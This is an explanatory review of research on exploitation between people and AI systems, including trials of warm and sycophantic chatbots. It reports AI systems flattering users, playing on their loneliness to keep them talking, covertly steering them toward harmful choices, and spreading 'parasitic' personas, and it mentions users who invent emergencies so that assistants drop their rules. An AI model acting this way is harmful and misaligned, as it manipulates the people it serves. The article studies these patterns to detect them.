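# Detecting exploitative patterns between people and AI systems: longitudinal studies, labelled conversations and classifiers

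## What counts as exploitation between a person and an AI system

An exploitative pattern is recurring conduct in which one party gains by using the other's weakness or goodwill in a way that harms them. The classic cases involve moneylenders, employers and con artists. Researchers now apply the idea to conversations between people and chatbots, in both directions. A companion app may use a subscriber's loneliness to keep them talking, and the subscriber may trick or bully an assistant trained to be helpful.

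Conversations between people and AI systems are now routine. *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment on language models that adapt to their users, cites surveys in which around a quarter of US adults and over half of UK adults reported using AI daily. Researchers look for exploitation in these conversations by following the same users for weeks or months, labelling messages by written rules, and building classifiers that apply the labels automatically. They sometimes also feed the labels back into a model's training. Each method needs a definition of exploitation that excludes conversations that are merely unpleasant, unwise or long.

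### Four questions to ask of a conversation

Philosophers have done most of the work on the concept of exploitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them, using their vulnerability for one's own benefit. Most philosophers, though not all, hold that the exploiter must benefit and that the benefit must come at the other's expense. Someone assessing a conversation can therefore ask who gains, at whose expense, and what weakness or goodwill the gain depends on.

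Measuring exploitation raises the further question of whether the conduct recurs. Philosophers will call a single sale exploitative, but someone reading chat logs knows far less about each exchange than a philosopher knows about an invented case. Repetition helps the reader distinguish a habitual way of treating people from a clumsy sentence.

Whether one party gains "at the other's expense" depends on the baseline. In the encyclopedia's example, a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. She is better off than if nobody had sold her any, but worse off than if she had paid a fair price, and the comparison with the fair price explains why we would call the sale exploitative. Companion chatbots raise the same problem. A man who talks to one every evening may well be less lonely than he would be with no company at all, so a study that compares him with people who have no chatbot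 could report a benefit. He may still lose more money, sleep or time with friends than he would with a chatbot that nobody had tuned to hold his attention, and a study would need that second comparison to detect the loss.

The word "exploitation" also carries a moral charge, which makes data harder to label. Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, argued that this charge is not part of the word's meaning. On his account, to exploit a person is to use her or her capacities by taking advantage of a vulnerability, and the belief that this is typically wrong is separate from the definition. Many philosophers disagree and include unfairness in the concept. Wood's definition is more convenient for measurement, because two people can agree that a user took advantage of a chatbot's tendency to please without first agreeing on whether a chatbot can suffer an injustice. Wood wrote about persons, however, so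 applying his definition to chatbots extends it. There is a loose precedent in economics, where the neoclassical account that A. C. Pigou and Joan Robinson developed applies the word to any factor of production, including land and capital, that earns less than it adds to output.

Suppose a woman tells a companion chatbot that she is going to bed. It replies that it will be lonely without her, and she stays another half hour. This happens most nights. The company gains usage and perhaps a renewed subscription, while she loses sleep. The exchange depends on her reluctance to hurt anyone's feelings. A researcher can identify this pattern without deciding what the chatbot wants.

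Suppose a man learns that an assistant will drop one of its rules if he invents an emergency, and he invents one every week. He gets answers the assistant would otherwise refuse by taking advantage of a readiness to help that the developers meant for people in real trouble. It is much less clear who loses. It may be the developer, a third party harmed by the answer, or other users, who find the assistant more suspicious of them once the developer tightens the rule. It may also be the AI system.

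In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) suggest, as something to investigate, that one source of such conduct may be that people count on a machine to cooperate but feel little duty to cooperate in return. Experimenters can measure this quite exactly in economic games, as a player's choice to defect against a partner he expects to cooperate, but ordinary conversation has no defined payoffs.

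### What falls outside

Harm that benefits nobody is not exploitation. The encyclopedia contrasts medical students, whose seniors insult them, with interns, who work long hours for low pay. Hospitals plausibly gain from the interns' work, but nobody gains, in any normal sense, from the insults, so the interns are exploited while the students are abused. Similarly, a chatbot that states the wrong dose of a medicine harms the user without exploiting him. A user who swears at a chatbot out of boredom is abusive but not exploitative. His insults would count as exploitation if they regularly got him answers that politeness did not. Counting insults is therefore a poor way to estimate how often users exploit AI systems.

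Someone can exploit another person and still lose money overall because of costs he did not foresee. Whether an exploiter must benefit at all is unsettled. The encyclopedia's test case is a sweatshop owner who drives his workers hard and then finds that the product has no market value. A companion app that plays on loneliness but gains no extra usage from it raises the same question. In practice, researchers can look at what the conduct brings in, such as minutes, messages and renewals, rather than at the company's profits.

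Sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, is harder to classify because it can be a means of exploitation but isn't always. Flattery fits the definition if it keeps users coming back to their detriment, but it is only a defect if it results from a careless training run and changes nobody's behaviour. Users also contribute to sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a longitudinal experiment in which users could choose between neutral, challenging and sycophantic systems. Having the choice did not reduce their preference for sycophancy. The paper also cites evidence that users push systems towards validation in real conversations. This preference does not rule out exploitation, just as the hiker can be exploited despite wanting the water.

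Heavy use alone is weak evidence of exploitation. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), by researchers at Google and its Jigsaw unit, draws on ethnographic data from 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. These users consistently linked sustained use to gains in their own agency, which often outweighed their worries about accuracy and reliability. Google sells such systems, and people can perceive a gain while missing a harm, but counting all 51 as victims would contradict their own accounts and would need evidence. Researchers who label real conversations therefore look beyond frequency to signs such as emotional overreliance (dependence that has become compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing) or disempowerment potential (the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, values or actions). Both terms concern harm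 to the user and leave open who gains.

As for the single rude or manipulative message, it is a reason to read the next fifty.

### Intent, victims and the user's side

The encyclopedia leaves open whether one person can exploit another by mistake, and language models make the question pressing. If training rewards replies after which users keep talking, a model may learn habits that keep lonely people talking, even though no engineer wanted that and the model has no plan. The forum essay *Immunodeficiency to Parasitic AI* compares this to a fungus that makes an ant climb to a good height for spreading spores. The effect on the ant is the same whether or not the fungus is conscious. Yasseri and colleagues likewise distinguish observable machine behaviour from the intentions that people read into it. For labelling, this means recording what the system did and what followed.

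The gain from exploitation may go to someone other than the AI system. In its discussion of social structures, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an institution can make people vulnerable to exploitation while someone else benefits. Similarly, a chatbot's habits can make users vulnerable while its maker earns the revenue. The entry also cites the philosopher Gabriel Wollner, who holds that a structure exploits when it puts someone in a position where she can maximise revenue only by taking unfair advantage of others. A company whose rivals all compete for users' attention may be in roughly that position.

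Users have intentions and sometimes state them, but it is hard to judge whether they are exploiting an AI system, because philosophers and scientists dispute whether such a system has any interests to harm. Anyone who thinks it might have interests has a reason to keep records now, since it would be difficult to reconstruct later how millions of people had treated these systems. Even people who find the idea absurd have reasons to measure what users do.

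Conduct towards machines may carry over into conduct towards people. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Shirado and colleagues in which pairs of participants remotely drove robotic vehicles in a repeated coordination task. The experimenters varied braking and steering assistance and whether the drivers could communicate. They tracked the concessions drivers made in each round and how drivers behaved after the assistance was removed, which revealed effects on reciprocity that a measure of immediate performance would have missed. So a machine between two people can change how they treat each other. The experiment does not test the much bigger claim that bullying a chatbot makes someone a worse colleague or parent.

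Safety is a more direct concern. A user who persuades an assistant to break its rules may gain the means to hurt someone, and users share such tricks with each other.

Exploitation can also affect the system itself. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes the signals that a chatbot with memory can pick up even when users state no preference: which topics they pursue or avoid, which phrasings they accept or reject, how long they stay and when they leave. Someone who manipulates the chatbot also supplies such signals. If its developers then train on the conversations, they may teach the next model to give in sooner, or to distrust honest users because of how dishonest ones behaved.

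### Personas as parasites

Biology offers an account of exploitation that does not require intent. In 2025 Adele Lopez described "spiral personas", characters that a chatbot adopts in long conversations and that then spread to other users and other models. These characters often talk mystically about spirals and awakening. They spread through "seeds", short prompts that call up a similar character in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", stored text from which a particular character can resume. Lopez compared the user and persona to partners in a symbiosis and used "parasitism" only for cases in which the user is harmed.

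*Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, extends the comparison by arguing that parasitism tends to evolve wherever there are entities with resources, ways of capturing those resources, and means of reproduction and transmission. People have time and attention, chatbots write persuasively, and forum posts, copied prompts and training data carry text between people and models. On this view the parasite is the pattern of information that gets copied, and the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could therefore be sincerely friendly and still belong to a pattern that spreads by exhausting its users. If personas that appear to suffer get more help from users, selection will favour the appearance of suffering, and perhaps actual suffering, which makes a persona's complaints hard to interpret as evidence about AI welfare.

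The predictions rest on a trade-off in which a parasite does better by taking more from its host, up to the point where the host fails before passing it on. A persona that persists through one long private relationship needs a user who can keep that relationship going, which should favour milder harm. One that spreads through forum posts needs the user to function only long enough to post. One that spreads by seeding the training data of future models needs nothing from the user after the upload, and where models infect each other directly, there is no longer any selection against harm to people. According to the essay, distinct strains should therefore appear, and a phenomenon that still looks uniform in late 2026 would be evidence against strong selection.

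This changes what "gain" means, because a pattern of text has no interests and benefits only as a virus does, by becoming more common. A reader commenting on *Persona Parasitology* suggests a more ordinary mechanism, in which training a model for engagement or upvotes would teach it to produce vaguely spiritual talk for the people who respond to it. If the reader is right, a company again benefits, through higher usage, and the biological analogy adds little.

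Another objection to the parasite framing is that some users help their chatbot willingly. They believe it is a sentient being in a precarious position, and they post its manifestos as a kind of humanitarian aid. Hosts do not usually volunteer for their parasites, so misguided altruism may describe these people better than infection does. Defenders of the framing reply that a host's willingness does not change what the parasite does to it. This seems right but incomplete. Con artists also exploit generosity, which is why the definition mentions goodwill, but it also matters where the user's belief came from. If the chatbot introduced and reinforced the idea that it needed rescuing, the pattern works through the user's altruism. If the user arrived with the idea and the chatbot went along with it, "exploitation" fits less well, and the user is partly driving the pattern. To tell these cases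 apart, one has to know who raised the idea first.

### Why one reply is not enough

Most safety tests of language models score single replies to prepared prompts. This works for a slur or a recipe for poison, where the harm is in the text, but it works badly for exploitation. If a student uses a chatbot as a companion for several months, every reply might pass such a test while the replies together lead her to rely on it for more decisions and spend more of her evenings with it. Small biases add up, attachment forms slowly, and some behaviour, such as a chatbot's talk of its own desires, may begin only after several turns. The effect also depends on the reader, so a warm message that one person forgets at once may keep another awake. Manipulative wording alone does not establish that anyone was manipulated, because that requires a measurement of the person.

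*The User-In-Context Framework* argues that a user and a chatbot have also both changed between their tenth interaction and their five-hundredth, because each has been responding to a version of the other shaped by the conversations in between. A snapshot from the end of that history shows a settled routine but doesn't show who led whom into it.

*Tailored to you* is a small example of what repeated measurement can detect. Over successive sessions, participants felt closer to the model and voluntarily disclosed more about themselves. Several of the study's effects followed the number of sessions and were similar in all its experimental groups. The study makes no causal claim about closeness and disclosure, since either might lead to the other or familiarity might produce both. It suggests that later work use a cross-lagged panel model, which tests whether closeness in one session predicts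 disclosure in the next after allowing for earlier disclosure, and whether disclosure predicts later closeness in the same way. This would give the order of events without proving a cause, but the order alone would help with the altruists above.

Long studies also have problems. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), which compares ways of collecting such data, notes that controlled trials cover short periods and that people behave differently when they know someone is logging their chats. Simulated conversations expose nobody to harm, but they can stray from their intended course. Studying single replies is still useful, because once an experiment with people has linked a kind of reply to a measurable harm, researchers can search millions of conversations for it with little effort.

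### Codebooks, classifiers and agreement

A search for exploitation in conversations starts from a codebook, a set of written definitions and examples that people, called coders, use to label messages. Whoever writes the codebook has to decide how much of the definition of exploitation coders can apply to text. Coders can identify an appeal to loneliness in a transcript and count how often it recurs. The gain mostly shows up outside the transcript, in usage figures or in what a user does with an answer, and the harm shows up in somebody's life. These labels can therefore identify some elements of exploitation, but establishing the others requires other evidence.

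Coders disagree, and the usual measure of their agreement is kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose that two coders read 100 messages and decide for each whether it contains an exploitative appeal.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 2 | 2 |
| First coder: no | 2 | 94 |

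The two coders agree on 96 of the 100 messages, but most of that agreement could arise by chance, because each coder says "yes" to only 4 per cent of the messages and "no" to 96 per cent. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would both say "yes" 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of the time and both say "no" 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216 of the time, a chance agreement of 0.9232. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232), or about 0.48, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The coders agree on two of the six messages that at least one of them flagged. If the second coder had answered "no" to every message, they would still have agreed on 96, but kappa would have been zero. If the appeals had been common, with 48 messages flagged by both coders and 48 by neither, the same 96 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.92.

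The difference comes from the base rate, which is how common a pattern actually is. A classifier assigns labels automatically, and can be anything from a list of suspicious words to a language model that reads the codebook and labels each item (an LLM judge). Its precision is the share of flagged items that are real cases, and its recall is the share of real cases that it flags. If 100 of 10,000 messages are exploitative, a classifier that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones produces 90 correct flags and 495 false ones. Its recall is 90 per cent, but its precision is only about 15 per cent. A researcher who used the share of flagged messages to estimate how common the pattern is would report nearly 6 per cent, when the true figure is 1 per cent. If 2,000 of the 10,000 messages were exploitative, the same classifier's precision would be about 82 per cent.

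False alarms are more likely in longer conversations. If a better classifier wrongly flags only 1 per cent of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, about 63 per cent of harmless 100-message conversations will contain at least one flag. Requiring three flags lowers that share to about 8 per cent, so requiring a pattern to recur also reduces false alarms. However, real errors tend to cluster. One user's unusual phrasing can cause repeated false flags that look just like a real pattern.

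## Randomised trials that follow users for weeks

A randomised controlled trial randomly assigns similar people to different chatbots to estimate, for example, how a lonely user's month would have gone with a different one. Coders cannot tell this from her transcripts, however well they label them.

### How the design works

Researchers recruit a sample and measure everyone before the first conversation, usually with questionnaires on matters such as loneliness or depression. The answers give each person a baseline score. A random procedure then assigns each participant to a condition, for example a warm chatbot or a formal one. Participants talk to their chatbot on a fixed schedule, answer a few questions along the way, and fill in the original questionnaires again at the end. The simplest estimate of the effect compares the change in one group with the change in the other:

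effect = (average change with the warm chatbot) − (average change with the formal chatbot)

Suppose that loneliness, on a 100-point scale, falls from 40 to 37 in the group using a warm chatbot and from 40 to 35 in the group using a formal one. The warm chatbot left people 2 points lonelier than the formal one did. A researcher who had only the warm group would report that the chatbot reduces loneliness, even though some of the fall may have happened without any chatbot, because people often volunteer for such studies at a low point and then recover anyway. To estimate the difference between the groups more precisely, researchers often fit a regression that predicts each person's final score from their condition and baseline score.

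Some participants will lose a job or a partner during the month. Random assignment will put roughly equal numbers of them in each group, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference between the groups chance alone would produce. A larger difference suggests that the chatbot had an effect.

The amount of use is not randomised, because participants choose it. For example, suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users and no effect on any of them. Over a month, 300 of them go through a breakup and become 10 points lonelier, and 200 of those 300 start using the chatbot heavily. The other 700 become no lonelier, and 100 of them also become heavy users. On average, heavy users will have become 6.7 points lonelier and light users 1.4, so the chatbot will appear to increase loneliness. Adjusting for baseline loneliness would not help, because the breakups happened after the baseline was measured.

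Dropout and selective reporting can bias even randomised trials. If the unhappiest people stop using the warm chatbot but not the formal one, the warm one will look better than it is, so researchers report how many people dropped out of each group. Many also preregister their trials by publishing the planned analysis before collecting the data. This makes it harder to measure thirty outcomes and report only one that changed by chance.

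### Warmth in measured doses

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of a model seeking a relationship with its user. They defined relationship-seeking as cues such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, and actions such as gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user.

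An experimenter could simply instruct a model to be warm. But participants can undo such an instruction by asking the model to act more like a tool, and words like "fairly warm" do not define a dose. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector instead. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which the experimenter adds to the activations at one layer:

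steered activations = original activations + λ × v

v is the vector and λ sets its strength. A positive λ makes replies more relationship-seeking, a negative λ makes them colder and more formal, and a λ of zero leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. To find v, the researchers assembled about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one relationship-avoiding reply. They then trained v so that adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more probable and subtracting it made them less probable. They did not change the rest of the model, Meta's openly available Llama-3.1-70B.

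The method was fairly robust to requests to change style. In simulated conversations, these requests moved the steered model by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about 4 points for models following a written persona. However, the simulations used doses of ±1.5, while the trial used nothing stronger than ±1.

For the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 1,996 of them had at least one conversation. The sample matched the census on age, gender and race. The trial randomly assigned each person to one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), to emotional topics or UK policy debates, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Participants talked to their model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They rated it after each conversation and every Friday answered questions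 about attachment. Before and after the four weeks, they completed standard scales of depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connectedness. About 91 per cent of those who started reached the final session, and dropout did not differ between conditions.

The table gives average differences between people assigned to positive doses and people assigned to negative ones. Ratings run from 0 to 100, and health scores are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread.

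| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no detectable difference) |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the model | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (no detectable difference) |
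| Social health | +0.04 SD (no detectable difference) |

Participants found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, because they had tired of the warm models and grown to like the cold ones. A developer who trains on users' approval after one session would therefore overestimate how much users will like a warm model a month later.

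Participants remained attached to the AI. Their sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose over the month in every condition, and faster with the warmer models. Kirk and colleagues borrow a distinction from addiction research and describe people as "wanting" the AI more while "liking" it less. However, most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may reflect the approaching end of the study more than a steady growth in attachment.

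The researchers also measured attachment through behaviour. At the end of the study, participants learned that the servers would shut down, and they could either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Their pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Forty-four per cent said goodbye, and the rate was highest for a moderately warm model. But many people also said goodbye to the coldest model, and the average rate did not differ between warm and cold models. This measure therefore only partly supports the attachment finding.

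Most of the effects peaked at a dose of 0.5 and weakened at 1, where the warmth seems to have put people off. Kirk and colleagues also had a language model score 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025, and estimated that the median 2025 release corresponded to a dose of 0.28. If that is right, commercial models were already fairly close to the dose that produced the most attachment, although the estimate rests on single replies to test prompts.

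The researchers sorted participants by whether their liking and their sadness at parting rose or fell over the month. In 23 per cent, sadness rose while liking fell, which the paper calls a signal of dependency formation. There was one additional case for every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a warm model, compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one. The sorting uses only the direction of each trend, so someone whose ratings barely moved can count as a case, and being counted falls well short of a diagnosis of dependence.

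The warm models had no detectable effect on health. For emotional health, the 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly the range of effects compatible with the data) was −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations (SD), so any average effect is probably very small. Discussing emotional matters rather than politics left people with slightly worse emotional health at the end of the month, a difference of −0.06 SD (interval −0.11 to −0.01). This is equivalent to less than one point on an IQ scale, where one SD is 15 points.

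Kirk and colleagues then compared both groups with 1,506 other people who had talked to the AI only once. Those who had spent a month on emotional topics were no better or worse off, while those who had spent it on politics were better off. This suggests that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took the place of something more useful. This comparison is weaker evidence because participants were not randomly assigned to have one conversation or twenty.

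The zero in the table is a comparison between warm chatbots and cold ones. Everyone in the main trial talked to a chatbot for a month, so the result doesn't show that a month of use is harmless. It does show that people's health was no worse than it would have been with a plainer product, which is the comparison introduced earlier with the lost hiker's fair price. But the warm models increased people's intention to seek AI companionship later, which is worth money to the seller, without improving their health or giving them more helpful answers. The seller gains and the user has no measured loss except time, so this meets only part of the definition of exploitation.

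The trial cannot separate the effects of friendliness from those of sycophancy, because steering the model to be friendlier also made it more sycophantic. On standard tests, its sycophancy rose from 37 per cent at a dose of −1.5 to 89 per cent at 1.5.

### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* varied only how much the AI agreed with users. The researchers gave three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o the same instructions on tone and format. The sycophantic version supported the user's views, the neutral version set out several perspectives, and the challenging version raised counterarguments. Language models tend to flatter users without being asked, so the researchers used a second step to remove validating phrases from each neutral reply.

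The paper reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants. Three were single-session studies done to prepare for the long trial. In one, 228 people described a personal problem and rated how much they would value different kinds of support from someone close to them or from an AI. They wanted understanding and recognition much more from people than from an AI, but wanted practical advice about equally from both. In another, 391 people discussed a problem with the sycophantic or the neutral version. They rated the sycophantic version higher on emotional support (d = 0.54) and recognition (d = 0.73), but no higher on practical advice. Cohen's d expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The sycophantic version was therefore rated higher on the kinds of support that the 228 participants wanted more from people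 than from an AI.

A further 592 people first named the friend, partner or relative they would normally ask for advice, then discussed their problem with one of the two versions. Those who got the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (d = 0.18) and were more inclined to feel that they had already talked the problem through (d = 0.26). These expectations were measured minutes after a conversation and do not show that anyone's friendships changed.

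The researchers ran a three-week trial in which they randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of the AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations, about one every other day, on topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user had done or was considering something unwise, so that uncritical support could do real harm. This choice makes differences between the versions easier to detect, but it may also make them larger than in everyday use.

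Participants normally prefer to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale with the sycophantic version than with the neutral version (d = 0.19). The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. The sycophantic group also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

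Of the four primary outcomes the researchers preregistered, only the preference for AI over people differed detectably between the sycophantic and neutral groups. The other three were how understood participants felt by other people, their intellectual humility, and how highly they rated themselves. Satisfaction with social life was preregistered only as an exploratory measure, so that finding needs replication more than the one on preference for AI.

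The paper reports that people in the neutral group felt 0.56 points less understood by the AI than by the people in their lives, while the gap in the sycophantic group was only 0.13 points. A statistical analysis attributed about 41 per cent of the loss of satisfaction to this narrower gap. This explanation is plausible, but the trial randomised which chatbot people used, not how understood they felt, so something else that sycophancy changes could have caused both the narrower gap and the lower satisfaction.

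Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial felt less understood as the weeks went by, while participants in this trial felt more understood, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. The trials used different models, topics and questions, and nobody has yet tested which of these differences matters.

In a separate, single-session study, 500 people tried all three versions without labels and voted for the one they preferred. The sycophantic version won 54.6 per cent of the votes, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company seeking more engagement would therefore have a commercial reason to offer a sycophantic AI, even if its users later find their friends a little less satisfying.

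### When researchers assign the amount of use

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (open-ended, non-personal or personal). Every condition involved a chatbot. They measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the AI, and problematic use.

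The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. The first version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (March 2025), reported some effects of voice and topic, so accounts that rely on it are out of date. If the groups were about equal in size, each mode had about 327 people, and comparing two modes would reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 SD or more, or somewhat smaller ones with adjustment for baseline scores. The trial could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Kirk and colleagues found for emotional topics.

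Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever their condition. Those who trusted the chatbot more and felt more socially attracted to it also reported more dependence and more problematic use. Although the trial was randomised, the amount of use was not, so these results don't show that heavy use harms people. We would expect the same pattern if people turned to a chatbot when their month was going badly, as in the example of the breakups.

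To find out whether AI use itself does harm, researchers have to assign people to use it. Fréget, Reshef and Senik, in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked one group of French adults to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, and another group to carry on as usual. They planned the trial for January and February 2026, according to its AEA RCT Registry entry, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports 12,365 participants, about half of them in the AI group.

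The daily conversations increased loneliness and depressive feelings and lowered life satisfaction. Osmonbekov reports that people in the AI group also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. Because the request was assigned at random, the difference cannot be explained by lonely people being more drawn to chatbots. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people less inclined to go out or call somebody, but this explanation is conjecture.

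The French result is in tension with that of Kirk and colleagues, whose participants were about as healthy after a month of emotional conversations as people who had only one. Kirk and colleagues' comparison was not randomised, so the French evidence deserves more weight on this point. However, the French control group had no daily task, and thinking about one's own life every day might lower some people's mood even if they used a notebook instead of an AI.

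A smaller trial, described in UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, made nearly the same comparison. It randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal, though the study gives no sign that it did worse.

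The French trial also says little about which behaviour of a chatbot does the damage, because the participants picked their own tools.

### Manipulation in a single session

The longer trials measured how a chatbot's style affects people. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead gave the chatbot a hidden aim in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Their 233 participants worked through three invented scenarios, either about money, such as choosing a product, or about emotional problems, such as handling a conflict. Each scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent, and rated them again.

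Participants were randomly assigned to one of three agents. The neutral agent tried to help them. The first manipulative agent had covert instructions to steer them towards a harmful option, and the second had the same kind of aim plus a set of established psychological tactics, such as charm and guilt.

In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42 per cent of cases with either manipulative agent and 13 per cent with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, they did so in about 60 per cent of cases with the manipulative agents. For the neutral agent, the paper gives 28 per cent in its results and 36 per cent in its abstract, but the gap is large either way. A control group matters here because many people moved to a bad option even after talking to an agent meant to help them.

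The agent told only to pursue a hidden aim got participants to switch almost as often as the one also given a list of tactics. This is worrying if a company gives its assistant a sales target, even without instructions on how to persuade. Most participants also found the manipulative agents helpful, including 87 per cent of those who discussed money with the agent without the list.

This experiment comes closer to the definition of exploitation than the longer trials do, because an agent with a concealed interest used people's trust to move them towards a worse choice. But participants met the agent only once, the money was imaginary, and nobody checked a week later whether they still preferred the worse option. Someone whom an assistant misleads may later distrust it, or may rely on it more. In the emotional scenarios, people seemed slightly more likely to make harmful switches as the single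 session went on, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). The trial shows that people are susceptible to manipulation, but not whether the susceptibility lasts long enough to sustain a pattern of exploitation.

### Limits of the trials

In two of the longer trials, researchers paid people to come back, whereas a companion app earns money when people return of their own accord. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour with bonuses for completed weeks, and participants in the sycophancy trial received an extra $10 for completing all 12 sessions. The researchers also set the length of the conversations, at 5 to 10 minutes in one trial and 7 to 20 turns in the other. This makes the conditions comparable, but it largely fixes how much people use the AI, which is what a company would try to increase by exploiting them. Ratings of future intentions and the goodbye task are partial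 substitutes for measuring voluntary use.

The trials also lasted only three or four weeks, which is long enough for novelty to wear off but perhaps not for a friendship to lapse. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* describes a longer randomised trial, which is to follow people for several months and measure how AI use affects both what they expect of others and whether they help or harm them. The trial is part of a project dated January to December 2026.

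Models change faster than researchers can run and publish trials. Kirk and colleagues needed a model whose activations they could alter, and they acknowledge that the one they used was far smaller than the leading systems of the time. The sycophancy trial ran in early 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Developers have since replaced both models. The findings about human reactions may well carry over to newer models, though the effects may differ in size.

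Ethics limits which treatments researchers may assign. Sabour and colleagues used hypothetical choices, excluded people whose health conditions made them vulnerable to distress, and told everyone the truth afterwards. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to report harm and stop a session. No ethics committee is likely to let researchers assign depressed teenagers to a chatbot built to isolate them. The trials therefore tested fairly mild treatments on mostly robust adults. They would also tend to miss rare harms. If one user in 1,000 suffered a crisis, a group of 400 would have about a two-in-three chance of containing no such case. Surveys that follow users without assigning them to anything can include more vulnerable people, but because those people choose their own use, its effects are harder to separate from their reasons for choosing it.

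The longer trials measured wellbeing and attachment, which are not the same as exploitation. A depression questionnaire will not detect the loss to users who feel no different but pay each month for a companion they like less and less. A trial could measure exploitation more directly by letting people leave whenever they wanted and recording what they spent, how long they stayed and what they gave up to stay.

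## Following users through surveys and donated chat histories

Observational studies record what happens when people use whichever chatbot they like for as long as they like. Researchers can follow users for a year or read back through several years of chats to see how long people choose to talk and whether they quit. But researchers don't control who uses which chatbot or how much, so heavy users may differ from light ones in ways that no questionnaire covers.

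### A year on Character.AI

On Character.AI, people talk to invented characters who may act as friends, mentors or lovers. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 US adults who had used the app for more than a month, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Both times, the researchers measured how intensively participants used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how readily they told them personal things. They also asked six questions about wellbeing, including loneliness and satisfaction with life. They asked how much time participants spent with others in person only in the second survey.

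Engagement tended to last and to broaden. A year later, people who had used chatbots more intensively at the start used them more for companionship and disclosed more to them, even after the researchers controlled for earlier levels of both.

Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots. The researchers set their engagement at zero and kept them in the analysis. Dropping them would have left only people who still liked the product or couldn't give it up. However, the paper describes the 108 in one place as having stopped using chatbots and in another as having stopped using Character.AI. Zero would be wrong for anyone who had switched from Character.AI to ChatGPT. The main results were similar when the researchers analysed only the 331 people who had continued.

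The central claim is that companionship with a chatbot lowers wellbeing by reducing contact with people. The researchers estimated each step in standard deviations:

- one unit more companionship use went with 0.14 less time with other people
- one unit more time with other people went with 0.15 higher wellbeing

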